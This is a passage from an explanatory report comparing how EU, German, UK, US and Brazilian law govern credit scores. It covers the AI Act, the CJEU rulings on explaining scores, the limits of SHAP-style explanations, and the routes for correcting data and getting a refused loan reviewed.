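The Act distinguishes between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it. A bank that builds its own score is both. A bank that buys a score and substantially changes it also becomes a provider, as IT Finanzmagazin's *Für den Bias-Test im Kreditscoring bleibt nur ein Jahr* (2026) points out.

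| Duty | Who must do it | Who can see the result |
|---|---|---|
| Identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life | Provider | Supervisors |
| Check the quality of the data and look for bias | Provider | Supervisors |
| Keep technical documentation | Provider | Supervisors |
| Check that the system complies with the Act | Provider | The public sees the signed declaration |
| Register the system in an EU database | Provider | The public |
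| Assess the effects on people's rights before first use | Lender that uses the score | The lender sends the results to the supervisor |
| Monitor the system and put trained people in charge of oversight | Lender that uses the score | Supervisors |

The provider of a credit score does its own conformity check. It compares its quality management, design process and technical documentation with the Act's requirements, then signs a declaration that the score complies. It may hire an outside auditor but does not have to. In the part of the Act that covers credit scoring, only biometric systems, such as those that recognise people at a distance, may need an outside assessor. The July amendments confirm this.

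The lender's impact assessment must describe who the score will affect, how it could harm them, how staff will oversee it and what the lender will do if something goes wrong. Lenders can reuse relevant parts of the assessments they already carry out under data protection law. They do not have to publish the impact assessment.

For people outside the industry, the public database may be more useful. A provider's entry must describe the system's inputs and logic and include its instructions for use. Those instructions must state how accurate the system is and, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups. If providers take this seriously, the database could contain the accuracy figures that SCHUFA's pages on its score lack. But the provider calculates the figures itself, and nobody else has to confirm them before the score is used.

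Supervisors can demand the documentation and the data used to develop and test a scoring system, and in some cases its source code. For banks and other regulated financial institutions, the supervisor is normally the national financial supervisor. SCHUFA is not a bank, so a different authority may be responsible for it. Public bodies that enforce equality law can obtain documents through the supervisor, which must request them from the company if necessary. If the documents do not show whether discrimination occurred, the equality body can ask the supervisor to organise a technical test. An applicant who suspects discrimination therefore has reason to contact an equality body, which can obtain material the applicant cannot. The Act also gives some applicants a right to an explanation.

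### Scores that the Act may not cover

The high-risk category covers scores for individuals, but not scores for companies or systems that detect financial fraud. Systems that pose no significant risk are also exempt unless they profile people, so a credit score is unlikely to qualify. A provider that relies on this exemption must document its reasons and register the system. Since the July amendments, the public entry no longer has to summarise those reasons.

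Older systems may create a larger gap. The high-risk duties apply to a system already in use before 2 December 2027 only once its design changes significantly. The cut-off depends on when the first unit of the same type and model came into use, so a lender that adopts an old score in 2028 can still be exempt. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they have not changed, so a state lending scheme would have to meet requirements that a private lender with an equally old score could avoid.

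It is also unclear whether the Act covers simple scorecards. It applies only to AI systems, and the European Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude some uses of logistic regression, the method behind many scorecards. The guidelines are not binding, and lenders cannot safely assume that every scorecard is exempt.

Even if SCHUFA's score of March 2026 counts as an AI system, it could remain exempt until its design changes significantly, because it was in use long before the deadline. If SCHUFA later assigns new points to the same twelve criteria, supervisors or courts may have to decide whether that is a significant change.

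### Testing and responsibility in the UK

The British approach relies on the existing duties of lenders and their managers instead of a separate AI law. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how financial firms treat their customers, commissioned a review of AI in retail finance. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) found the existing framework sound and recommended changes to how the FCA applies it. The FCA's leadership will decide which recommendations to adopt.

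Mills holds that firms remain responsible for outcomes even when they use someone else's model. A lender could not excuse an unfair refusal by blaming the company that supplied its score. Existing rules also require named senior managers to take "reasonable steps" to prevent breaches in their areas. Mills acknowledges that this is harder to prove when a model changes often or a supplier controls it, and wants the FCA to clarify what it expects. In *Report issued by the Mills Review* (2026), the law firm A&O Shearman says it expects a publication on good and poor practice later this year.

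Mills recommends that firms keep testing models after putting them into use. A lender would watch for falling accuracy, unusual results and changes in the data, and would need a procedure for responding. This goes further than a single validation before launch, but the lender would still run the tests itself.

Mills also suggests that the FCA develop its own ability to assess models, because relying on assessments by firms and their suppliers may not be enough. The FCA would use its findings in supervision and publish general lessons, but it would not certify models, so applicants would still have no official confirmation that a particular score works as described.

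Examining lenders one at a time can also miss a problem they share. If ten lenders buy the same model and it underestimates a group of applicants, all ten may refuse those applicants, while each lender's results look similar to those of its competitors. Mills therefore recommends that the FCA compare outcomes across firms and track which models they have in common.

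## The right to an explanation of a score

Audits and examinations cover many applicants, and their results rarely reach someone whom a lender has just refused. That person can ask for an explanation of their own score or refusal. In the EU, this right rests mainly on data protection law, as the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted it in 2023 and 2025. American lenders must state their reasons for a refusal, but a few words are usually enough.

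### When a score counts as a decision

A lender refused a loan to a woman in Germany, called OQ in the court records, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held and to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the inputs and weights, citing trade secrecy. It said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. In 2020 the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint, and she went to court.

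Her case depended on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. The article generally forbids decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Where an exception allows such a decision, the person can ask whoever made it for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

On SCHUFA's account, nobody could have given OQ that information. SCHUFA knew how it had calculated the score but said that only the lender had made a decision, and the lender generally could not have explained a score that another company had calculated.

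On 7 December 2023, the CJEU held in *OQ v Land Hessen* that a credit bureau makes an automated decision by producing a score if the lender "draws strongly" on that score. The judges considered the word "decision" broad enough to include calculating a score, and nobody disputed that the bureau, SCHUFA, did this automatically. The effect on applicants was significant because, as the German court had found, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low.

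The bureau therefore has to explain its score. It also needs a legal basis for producing a score. That basis can be the person's explicit consent, a contract that requires the score, or a national law with suitable safeguards. The German court seriously doubted that the German law then in force qualified, because it regulated only the use of scores and not their production. Section 37a has since replaced that law.

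The Court did not specify how heavily a lender must rely on a score. A bank that refuses 95 of every 100 low scorers clearly draws strongly on the score. A bank that refuses 50 of them, after looking at their income and savings, could argue that the score was one factor among several. Applicants would struggle to dispute this because only the bank has the figures.

### A phone contract for ten euros a month

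In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by the company now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the company to explain the logic behind the assessment, and the company went to court, arguing that it had to protect a trade secret.

The court ruled against the company in October 2019. The company had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the court found that she could not tell from this how her score had come about. The judgment became final, but the company told her nothing more. The City of Vienna was responsible for enforcing the judgment but declined to do so because it thought the company had already explained enough.

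CK sued again, this time to have the judgment enforced. The Vienna court asked an expert what the company would have to disclose, and the expert listed four things:

- the personal data behind each factor, such as date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula
- the value the company had given CK for each factor
- the ranges within which different data earn the same value

The expert also wanted the company to list the scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check whether the explanation was true. She had good reason to doubt it, because the company had told her that her credit standing was very good, yet the assessment for the phone operator had found her unable to pay ten euros a month.

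The European Court of Justice ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on 27 February 2025, more than five years after the first Austrian judgment. It held that a person in CK's position has a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result. The company must give this explanation concisely and in plain language, however complex its system is.

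The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), states that people must be able to understand which of their data the company used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step in the calculation is enough by itself, because most people would not understand it. The judges suggested that a company could meet this requirement by telling a person how much the result would have changed with different data. They left the Vienna court to decide whether that would be enough for CK. If the company really had produced two conflicting results, it would also have to explain the difference.

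A points table like SCHUFA's is much simpler than the formulas the Court had in mind. Together with the person's own data and points, it might well be a sufficient explanation.

The ruling goes further than some national courts had. Górski (2026) reports in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* that an Amsterdam appeal court had required a company to disclose only the overall weights that applied to everyone. Such limited disclosure is hard to reconcile with a right to understand one's own result. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that the European right "now has content", whereas India has no comparable right.

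### Who weighs a trade secret

A company that considers part of an explanation secret can no longer simply withhold it. It must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the applicant's and decides how much the applicant may see. The same procedure applies if an explanation would reveal other people's data. Austrian law had generally denied people access when it would endanger a trade secret. The CJEU found this incompatible with the GDPR because the authority or court has to weigh the interests in each case.

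An authority could, for example, examine the whole formula and show the applicant only what the formula did with her data. This would protect the company's business and still let someone check its claims. But it depends on an authority that is willing to pursue the matter, and the two cases are not encouraging. Hesse's commissioner sided with SCHUFA. Austria's data protection authority sided with CK, but the city did not enforce the result.

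### What consumer credit law and the AI Act add

Since November 2026, the EU's new Consumer Credit Directive has given borrowers a further basis for an explanation. A lender that uses automated processing to assess a borrower must, on request, clearly explain the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. Górski points out that the assessment need only involve automated processing for this right to apply. The bank that refuses only half of its low scorers would therefore owe them an explanation too.

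Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. They can claim an explanation from the company that used the system, such as a lender or phone operator, even if an employee made the final decision. The right applies only if the system is high-risk, which includes systems for scoring individuals, and the decision significantly affects the person in a way that he or she considers harmful to health, safety or fundamental rights.

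The article applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide such a right. Górski concludes that the article is irrelevant to credit scoring because the Consumer Credit Directive takes precedence. This is plausible for ordinary consumer loans, but the conclusion is too broad because the Directive does not cover tenancies or most phone contracts. If an employee had considered CK's score along with other facts and refused her the phone contract, Article 86 might have been her best argument.

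It is doubtful whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 86*). The final text of the July amendments (Council of the EU, 2026) postponed three sections of the Act to December 2027. Article 86 is in none of them, so on a literal reading it has applied since August.

But the postponed sections include the rule that classifies systems as high-risk. The Act also exempts private companies that use older systems, which for now include every credit score in use, so a private lender that refuses an explanation under Article 86 now has the stronger argument. It would still have duties under data protection and consumer credit law.

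### Reasons in an American refusal

Under Regulation B, an American lender must notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses credit, it must state its specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. It cannot say merely that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or meet its internal standards.

Under the CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, the lender must give as reasons factors it actually scored and may not leave out any that was a principal reason, even if its connection to repayment is unclear, as with the age of the applicant's car. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it may write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. The commentary sets no maximum number of reasons but notes that more than four are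 unlikely to help.

If the lender used a credit score, a separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires it to disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if the number of enquiries is one of them. These factors do not replace the principal reasons, and the two lists can differ. For example, missed payments may have lowered someone's score the most, while the lender refused the loan because of a low income.

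Many lenders combine a score with a manual review. If the score alone leads to a refusal, the reasons must come from the score. If an applicant passes the scoring but an employee then refuses the loan, the reasons must come from the manual review. If a borderline score leads to a review and the lender then refuses the loan, the reasons must come from both stages.

### How a scorecard produces reasons

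Scoring systems usually store reasons as codes, which are short standard phrases linked to the lines of a scorecard. The lender chooses among them by comparing the applicant's points on each line with an average. Under the CFPB's commentary, the lender may use the average for people who scored at or just above the cut-off, the average for all applicants, or another method that gives similar results.

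On the invented scorecard from the start of the report, an applicant with one missed payment, a card at 60% of its limit and an eight-year-old account scores 580. The lender's cut-off is 600. With invented averages, the comparison might look like this:

| Fact | Applicant's points | Average at the cut-off | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 20 | 40 | 20 | 34 | 14 |
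| Share of credit limit in use | 20 | 28 | 8 | 36 | 16 |
| Age of oldest account | 20 | 12 | none | 12 | none |

The applicant lost most through the missed payment when compared with people at the cut-off, but through the card balance when compared with all applicants. Because there are only two shortfalls, the lender can list both, and the choice of average affects only their order. On a scorecard with a dozen facts, that choice can determine which four reasons the applicant sees.

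The first reason listed may also not be the best one to act on. This applicant cannot undo a missed payment, but reducing the card balance below 50% of the limit would add 20 points and bring the score to 600. A US lender does not have to mention this in its notice.

### Why complex models are harder to explain

A lender can see how much each fact contributes to a score on a scorecard, but not in a machine-learning model in which facts interact. For example, such a model might give 620 points to applicants with only a new job, only a new address or neither, but 580 to those with both. Together the two facts lower the score by 40 points, although neither lowers it alone.

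A popular method called SHAP divides the loss by adding the facts one at a time, in every possible order:

contribution of a fact = average change in the score when that fact is added, over all orders

If the new job is counted first, it doesn't change the score, and the new address then lowers it by 40 points. If the address is counted first, the job lowers the score by 40 points. On average, each fact lowers the score by 20 points. With many facts, there are too many combinations to try them all, so the software often has to estimate the averages.

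The answer also depends on whom the applicant is compared with. The calculation above compares the applicant with people who have neither a new job nor a new address. If the lender instead used recent graduates who all have new jobs, the calculation would attribute all 40 lost points to the address. Both results are mathematically correct, but they would lead the lender to give different reasons in the notice.

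Another method, LIME, builds a simple model that approximates the complex one for people similar to the applicant. The reasons it produces describe the simple model, which may not match the complex one closely.

Explaining what would have changed the result avoids having to divide the lost points between factors, but several explanations may be correct. In the example, either an old job or an old address would have restored the 40 points, and the company can choose which to mention. Some explanations are also useless to the applicant. Górski contrasts being told that a younger person would have got the loan, which the applicant can't act on, with being told to cancel some credit cards.

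Górski argues that technical explanations of this kind mostly help developers, and that applicants need a justification like the one a court gives, with the facts, the relevant rules and the reasoning that connects them. People would probably find that easier to understand and challenge. But a justification is useful for checking a score only if it describes what the system did, and a company can write a persuasive one that does not match its calculation. Dun & Bradstreet's "equal weighting" was easy to understand, yet it did not explain why the assessment for the phone operator had gone against CK.

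*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes presenting each explanation with its limits. For example, a card could warn applicants that the reasons given for their score depend on the group they are compared with.

### The withdrawn guidance on algorithms

The CFPB addressed these difficulties in two circulars. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) took the position that lenders using complex algorithms must still give specific and accurate reasons. A 2023 circular warned lenders not to tick the nearest phrase on the official sample form if it did not describe the real reason.

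The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* reports that the CFPB described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final" but decided not to enforce or rely on the guidance in the meantime.

The underlying duty remains because it comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B. The official commentary still requires reasons that accurately describe the factors the lender scored, and it makes no exception for complex models. If a lender refuses someone mainly because of how a model scored their shopping habits, but gives "credit history" as the reason, the notice is still unlawful. According to NCLC (2025), applicants' lawyers can also still use the circulars' reasoning in court. But the withdrawal removed an official statement that applied the rule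 directly to algorithms, and the CFPB has signalled that it will not act on that reading.

### One refusal, two explanations

Suppose a lender refuses the applicant with 580 points based only on that score, which it bought from a credit bureau. The table compares what the applicant might receive in the United States with a good explanation under European law.

| | American notice | European explanation |
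|---|---|---|
| Score | 580 | 580 |
| Data used | "Missed payments" and "share of credit limit in use" | A payment missed in March 2025, a card at 60% of its limit and an account opened eight years ago |
| How the data counted | Not required | The missed payment and the card balance lowered the score, and the old account raised it |
| What would have changed the result | Not required | 600 points with the card below half its limit, 620 without the missed payment |

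The American notice has the advantage of arriving soon after the refusal, with little effort by the applicant. In Europe, the applicant has to ask for the explanation, and perhaps ask both the bureau and the lender. The bureau knows how many points a lower card balance would add, but only the lender knows that 600 points would have been enough. A European company might also provide less detail than this, since the Court did not prescribe a format.

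### What the applicant could detect

Either document would help if the missed payment were a false entry. The American applicant would know to check the credit report for missed payments, while the European applicant would see which payment was at issue.

An error in the calculation is harder to find. Suppose an applicant missed the payment in November 2024, and a server fault like Equifax's keeps it in the score after the two-year limit. The American notice would correctly list "missed payments" as a reason, and an applicant who remembers missing one would suspect nothing. The European applicant would see the date and could compare it with the published two-year rule.

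Suppose the bureau secretly deducts 20 points for living in a certain postcode and leaves this out of the explanation. If the published specification includes the points table, the applicant can add up the points for the disclosed data and find that the total is 20 higher than the score. Without the table, nobody could detect the omission from either document. An individual explanation and a published specification are therefore much more useful together than separately.

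When the points are secret, an applicant has to rely on an obvious contradiction, such as CK's refusal despite her good credit standing. The Vienna expert's list of other people's scores would have allowed a proper check of her score. The CJEU did not give applicants a right to such a list, but a data protection authority can demand the information and compare the scores itself.

Discrimination is even harder to detect. If a score uses sex directly, a truthful explanation in Europe has to include that fact. The man whom Svea Ekonomi refused in Finland would have learned that the lender would have accepted him if he had been a woman. An American lender would have to mention sex only if it was a principal reason for the refusal, and a lender that knowingly broke the law would be unlikely to admit it in writing.

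Neither document would show whether a neutral fact harms one group more than another. An immigrant might learn that a new account lowered their score by 20 points, but not that other immigrants lose those points more often than people born in the country. A consumer organisation could collect several hundred European explanations and compare the scores of different groups. American notices are too brief for this. But people who ask for an explanation have mostly had a refusal or a bad score, so the organisation would learn little about the applicants whom lenders accepted.

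## Correcting data and having a decision reviewed

Even when an explanation shows refused applicants what went wrong, they may still need a company to correct a false record, recalculate the score or reconsider the decision. These are separate requests, and success with one does not automatically bring the others.

On the invented scorecard, a clerical mistake about a missed payment lowered an applicant's score from 620 to 580, below the lender's cut-off of 600. Once the record is corrected, the next score will be 620, but the refusal stands until the applicant asks the lender to look again or makes a new application. The people affected by Equifax's server fault in 2022 had correct files, so disputing an entry would not have helped them. They needed their scores recalculated. An applicant with a correct score of 580 and a new, better-paid job can only ask the lender to reconsider.

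| Request | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Correct a record | The bureau must investigate, normally within 30 days, and the furnisher must take part | The bureau or the company that reported the data must respond, normally within a month |
| Recalculate the score | No separate deadline; a lender gets a new score when it orders one | No separate deadline; new scores should use the corrected data |
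| Reconsider the decision | No general federal right; a complete new application must get an answer within 30 days | The lender must review it on request, but the new provisions set no deadline |

Some American mortgage lenders can order a "rapid rescore" within days of a correction, but borrowers cannot. FHA borrowers have more protection than most, because lenders must manually underwrite any application that TOTAL rates "refer".

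### An American dispute, step by step

The Fair Credit Reporting Act sets the timetable. Suppose a bureau receives a dispute on Monday, 2 March 2026.

1. By 6 March the bureau must notify the furnisher and pass on all relevant information from the consumer.
2. The furnisher must investigate, consider that information and report back. If it finds a mistake, it must also inform the other nationwide bureaus to which it sent the record.
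3. By 31 March the bureau must finish its own investigation. If the consumer sends more evidence in the meantime, it can take up to 15 days longer.
4. The bureau must correct or delete the entry if it is wrong or if nobody can verify it.
5. By 7 April the bureau must send the consumer the result.

The consumer has to dispute the entry with each bureau that holds it. A bureau may reject a dispute as frivolous, but must explain why within five business days. If the bureau deletes an entry, the consumer can require it to notify lenders that received the report in the past six months. The bureau may restore the entry only if the furnisher certifies that it is accurate, and must then tell the consumer.

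The fourth step favours consumers, because a furnisher that does not reply loses the dispute. But a furnisher can "verify" a debt by looking it up in its own records, which may contain the same mistake. ProPublica (2026) describes Rebecca Sheppard, an accountant whose score fell by about 85 points because of a $240,000 student loan that belonged to her ex-husband. She disputed the debt twice with the bureaus and then complained to the CFPB. All three bureaus replied that they had verified the debt, without addressing her documents. In December 2025 she tried again with a letter from the loan's account manager confirming that she was not responsible. TransUnion replied with a postcard saying it did not believe the request came from her.

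Credit bureaus have some reason to be suspicious of disputes, since credit repair firms send them large numbers about accurate debts, but their filters can also catch genuine disputes. Goodwin's *Looking Ahead to 2026* (2026) cites a 2023 CFPB warning that the bureaus' software rejects batches of complaints with common phrases, which is a problem for people who draft theirs with ChatGPT. A letter in the consumer's own words, with proof of identity and a receipt for delivery, is probably safer than a template.

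### How many files contain errors

The most careful study of American credit files is an old one, published in 2012. In it, the Federal Trade Commission had 1,001 consumers review their files from all three big bureaus with expert help and dispute what looked wrong.

| Result | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Found a possible error that could affect their score | 26% |
| Had at least one file changed after a dispute | 21% |
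| Had a score change as a result | 13% |
| Moved into a better risk category | 5% |

The last figure is the best estimate of how many people had an error that could have made credit more expensive. The second figure means that about four in five people who found a possible error got a change, though they had more help than most consumers get. The study may have counted some accurate entries as errors, because bureaus also delete entries that nobody verifies, and it may have missed errors that furnishers wrongly confirmed as accurate. In a 2015 follow-up, about 70% of the participants with unresolved disputes still believed their files contained mistakes.

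Surveys of volunteers produce higher figures. In a 2024 project by the consumer organisation Consumer Reports, 44% of participants found at least one error. People who suspect a problem are more likely to volunteer, and many of the errors, such as a misspelt name or an old address, do not affect a score. The German evidence is weaker still. A quarter of the people who answered a call for experiences with scoring reported false data, but vzbv warns that this figure is not representative.

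### Complaints and relief in 2025

Consumers who cannot resolve a problem with a bureau can complain to the CFPB, which forwards the complaint and publishes how the company classified its response. The CFPB received about 5.8 million complaints about credit and other consumer reports in 2025, or 88% of all its complaints, according to its *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026). It received about 150,000 in 2019, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Revises Complaint Portal After Credit Reporting Surge*. This nearly 40-fold increase does not measure how much files have worsened, because one person with one error may complain about three bureaus and a furnisher, and the CFPB attributes part of the growth to credit repair firms, advice on social media and AI agents.

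Companies reported giving non-monetary relief, such as a corrected entry, in 40% of the credit reporting complaints they received, and only an explanation in 51%. Most of the rest got an administrative response, for instance because the company suspected fraud.

The average hides large differences between the bureaus. ProPublica found that Experian resolved nearly 20% of complaints in the consumer's favour in 2024 but less than 1% in 2025. TransUnion's rate had roughly halved by October 2025, while Equifax's mostly held up. The declines coincided with the CFPB's retreat from supervising the bureaus, and Equifax was the only one of the three under a new order to improve its handling of disputes. This suggests, but does not prove, that oversight matters. TransUnion says it now sends poorly documented complaints from third parties through another channel.

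The categories are also unreliable. The CFPB has found that companies defined non-monetary relief differently, so comparisons between bureaus are risky. Those differences alone cannot explain a sudden fall within one company, although Experian could have changed its own definition.

None of these figures gives the success rate of ordinary disputes, which the bureaus do not publish. Bureaus and consumers also disagree about who has filed a dispute. About 90% of complainants said they had disputed the problem first, according to the CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025). From 2024 to mid-2025, Equifax confirmed this in about 37% of cases and TransUnion in about 30%, while Experian's figure was around 90% or higher. This matters because a bureau must by law review a complaint about inaccurate data that follows a dispute. Since early 2026, the CFPB has also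 warned consumers on its website that companies may ignore complaints from people who did not dispute the entry first.

Companies have up to 60 days to respond to a complaint, and by mid-2025 all three bureaus were taking more than 50 on average. If the consumer who got a negative result on 7 April complained the same day, the answer could arrive as late as 6 June. That is more than three months after the original dispute, longer than a house seller is likely to wait.

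### Correcting a file in Germany

Under the GDPR, people can ask a bureau or the company that reported an entry to correct it. Whichever they ask normally has one month to tell them what it has done, or up to three in complex cases. While it checks the entry, they can ask it to restrict its use of the data, which should keep the entry out of new scores. It must pass any correction on to everyone who received the false data, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort.

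In practice, people can get stuck between the credit bureau and the company that supplied the data. vzbv quotes a woman in Berlin who had a negative SCHUFA entry from a mobile phone company with which she had no contract. SCHUFA told her it bases its entries on such reports, and neither the phone company nor its debt collector answered her. vzbv wants the bureau to be the single point of contact and to hold evidence for every entry.

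Section 30 of the Federal Data Protection Act, as published in the Bundesgesetzblatt and in force since 20 November 2026, requires credit databases to have procedures for keeping consumer loan data accurate. If an operator records arrears on a consumer loan, it must tell the borrower within 30 days. This would not have helped the woman in Berlin, because an unpaid phone bill is not a loan. Subsection 8 also requires a procedure that makes it easier to complain about the contents of a database.

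Section 37a may help her more, because an unpaid bill can generally count towards a score without a court judgment only if the customer has not disputed it. There are exceptions, and it is unclear whether it is enough to dispute a bill after the company has reported it. It is therefore safer for people to object in writing as soon as they receive a reminder for a debt they do not owe.

### The right to have a person review a refusal

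The EU's Consumer Credit Directive gives borrowers a right to human intervention whenever a lender's creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data. Germany implements it in section 30(6), under which borrowers can:

- get a clear explanation of the assessment
- present their own point of view
- have the lender review both the assessment and the decision

The lender must inform borrowers of these rights once the automated processing is complete. Section 30(7) adds duties after a refusal. If the lender refused because of information from a credit bureau, it must immediately tell the applicant and disclose the information it received, the database it consulted and the categories of data it considered. If it used automated processing, it must mention the right to a review by a person and explain how to contest the decision.

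Suppose a German lender refuses the applicant with 580 points. The notice names the bureau, and the explanation lists a missed payment in March 2025. The applicant replies that this was a clerical mistake and encloses a letter from the bank that reported the missed payment. The lender can consider the letter immediately, so the applicant may get the loan before the bureau corrects its file. But if nobody corrects the file, the next lender will see the same false entry.

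A review does not entitle an applicant to a loan. German lenders may lend to a consumer only if the assessment shows that repayment is likely, so a reviewer cannot approve a loan out of sympathy alone.

Section 30(6) covers ordinary consumer loans and similar financing, such as many instalment purchases, but not mortgages or rejections by a landlord or phone company. Section 37a(5) applies more broadly. It lets anyone facing a decision based on a score contest it, present their point of view and have a human decide. The German financial services research institute iff notes in *Bundestag stärkt Rechte von Verbraucher:innen bei der Kreditvergabe* (2026) that the Bundestag added this section on its own initiative rather than to implement the Directive. The institute describes the older European right to contest automated decisions as "very vague" in practice.

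The new subsection leaves much of that vagueness in place. It gives people the right against "a controller", the legal term for an organisation that decides how to use personal data. Both the bureau and the phone company are controllers. The phone company is the more natural choice, because only it can reverse its refusal of the contract. But the CJEU has held that a bureau's score can itself be a decision, so an applicant could reasonably write to both.

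Neither subsection sets a deadline for the review. The GDPR's one-month limit also applies to requests concerning automated decisions, so applicants can argue that it covers these reviews. That argument is strongest when no employee took part in the refusal. The new law provides for fines if a lender fails to tell applicants about their rights under section 30, but not if it reviews a decision poorly.

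### Britain and Brazil

The United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK GDPR's rules on automated decisions. Since February 2026, lenders have generally been able to make fully automated credit decisions without the applicant's consent, a contract that requires them or a specific law that allows them. Stricter conditions still apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin. Lenders must tell applicants about significant automated decisions, let them make representations and contest the decisions, and provide human intervention on request.

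These safeguards apply only if there was no "meaningful human involvement" in the decision. If an employee properly considers a score and then refuses a British applicant, the applicant has no right to a review under these rules, whereas a German borrower would have one. Lenders also have an incentive to add an employee and call the involvement meaningful. Whether it is meaningful depends on what the employee could see and change, which the applicant usually does not know.

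Brazil's data protection law gives people a right to a review of decisions based solely on automated processing, expressly including decisions about credit profiles. But the reviewer does not have to be human. The law passed in 2018 required review by a natural person, but a presidential measure removed that requirement before the law took effect. Congress tried to restore it in 2019, but President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed the provision.

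| Right | When it applies | Must a person carry out the review? |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, section 30(6) | The assessment for a consumer loan involves automated processing | Yes |
| Germany, section 37a(5) | A decision rests on a score | Yes |
| United Kingdom | A significant decision had no meaningful human involvement | Yes, if the applicant asks |
| Brazil | A decision rests solely on automated processing | No |

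A Brazilian lender could answer a request for review by rerunning the application through its software. This would help an applicant whose file has changed or whose score was miscalculated, but otherwise a fixed formula will produce the same score. Applicants can also ask for the criteria behind the decision, and if a company withholds them as a trade secret, the data protection authority may audit it for discrimination.

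### Whether reviewers change decisions

A reviewer who has only an applicant's score of 580 and the cut-off of 600 can do little except confirm that the score is too low. To justify a different result, the reviewer needs evidence that did not go into the score.

The invented scorecard shows how much evidence that takes. At 580 points the odds of repayment are 8 to 1, while the cut-off of 600 corresponds to 16 to 1, a default risk of about 6%. Suppose an applicant with 580 points has a permanent job, which is not included in the scorecard. If permanent jobs are twice as common among people with that score who repay as among those who default, the applicant's odds are 8 × 2 = 16 to 1, just enough for approval. An old bank account would not justify raising the odds, because it is already included in the score.

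Reviewers who override a formula on a hunch are less likely to improve on it. Since the psychologist Paul Meehl compared statistical prediction with expert judgement in 1954, most studies have found statistical prediction at least as accurate. Reviewers also risk accepting a computer's answer without checking it, a tendency known as automation bias. Reviews are therefore most promising when the applicant can supply a missing fact or prove a mistake.

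German lenders must assess the applicant's finances, including income and spending, neither of which is among SCHUFA's twelve criteria. Their staff must also have adequate knowledge of consumer loans. But section 30(6) does not require the reviewer to be independent of the original refusal or to have authority to depart from the lender's cut-off. A lender could satisfy the section's wording with a reviewer who never reverses a refusal, although an applicant could argue in court that this was not a genuine review.

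The reviewer's incentives also favour refusal. The lender sees the loss when a reviewer approves someone who defaults, but nobody finds out when a reviewer turns away someone who would have repaid. German law forbids banks to tie the pay of staff who assess creditworthiness to the number or share of applications they approve. This rule protects borrowers from loans they cannot afford, but it gives reviewers no incentive to look harder for wrongful refusals.

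Staff also have little time to review disputes. TransUnion had 171 workers for disputes covering 38 million entries in 2021, according to ProPublica. If each worked 2,000 hours a year, they would have about 32 seconds per entry. Software and furnishers handle much of the work, and TransUnion says it has since hired more people, but half a minute is too short for a worker to weigh a bank's letter against a furnisher's code.

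Reviews can overturn refusals when a lender takes them seriously. In 2011 the largest British banks set up an appeals process, overseen by an independent reviewer, for small firms that had been refused credit. In its first year the banks reversed about 40% of the refusals that firms appealed. The share of all refusals that were wrong may have been lower, because firms with a good case are more likely to appeal and a business can often add a new plan or fresh accounts. Consumers who ask for a review of a decision on a small loan may have less to add.

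The German rights are only two weeks old, so nobody can know yet how often reviewers will reverse a refusal. Sections 30 and 37a do not require lenders to publish the reversal rate. That rate alone would be hard to interpret, because a lender could raise it by initially refusing too many people or by approving bad risks on review. Outsiders could tell the difference if lenders also published the default rate for loans approved after a review. At the invented lender, about 6 defaults per 100 such loans would suggest that reviewers apply the same standard as the cut-off.

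## Complaints, penalties and lawsuits

Suppose the applicant with 580 points asks the bureau to correct the false missed payment and the lender to review its refusal, but the bureau confirms the entry and the lender never replies. The applicant can then complain to an ombudsman or a public authority, or go to court. Complaining is usually free but seldom leads to compensation, which a court can award if the applicant proves a loss.

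### Where to take the dispute

| Route | Cost to the applicant | Time | What the applicant must show | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ombudsman | Usually none | Often several months | A specific mistake, with the correspondence | A correction, a new review or a modest payment |
| Data protection authority | None | Often more than a year | That the company broke data protection law, for example by ignoring a request | An order, a reprimand or a fine, but no compensation |
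| Financial regulator | None | Up to 60 days for a company's reply through the CFPB | What went wrong | A reply from the company, and perhaps closer supervision |
| Individual lawsuit | Court and lawyers' fees | Months to years | A breach, a loss and a link between them | Compensation or a court order |
| Collective action | Usually little or nothing | Usually years | A problem that many people share | An order to stop, or compensation for the group |

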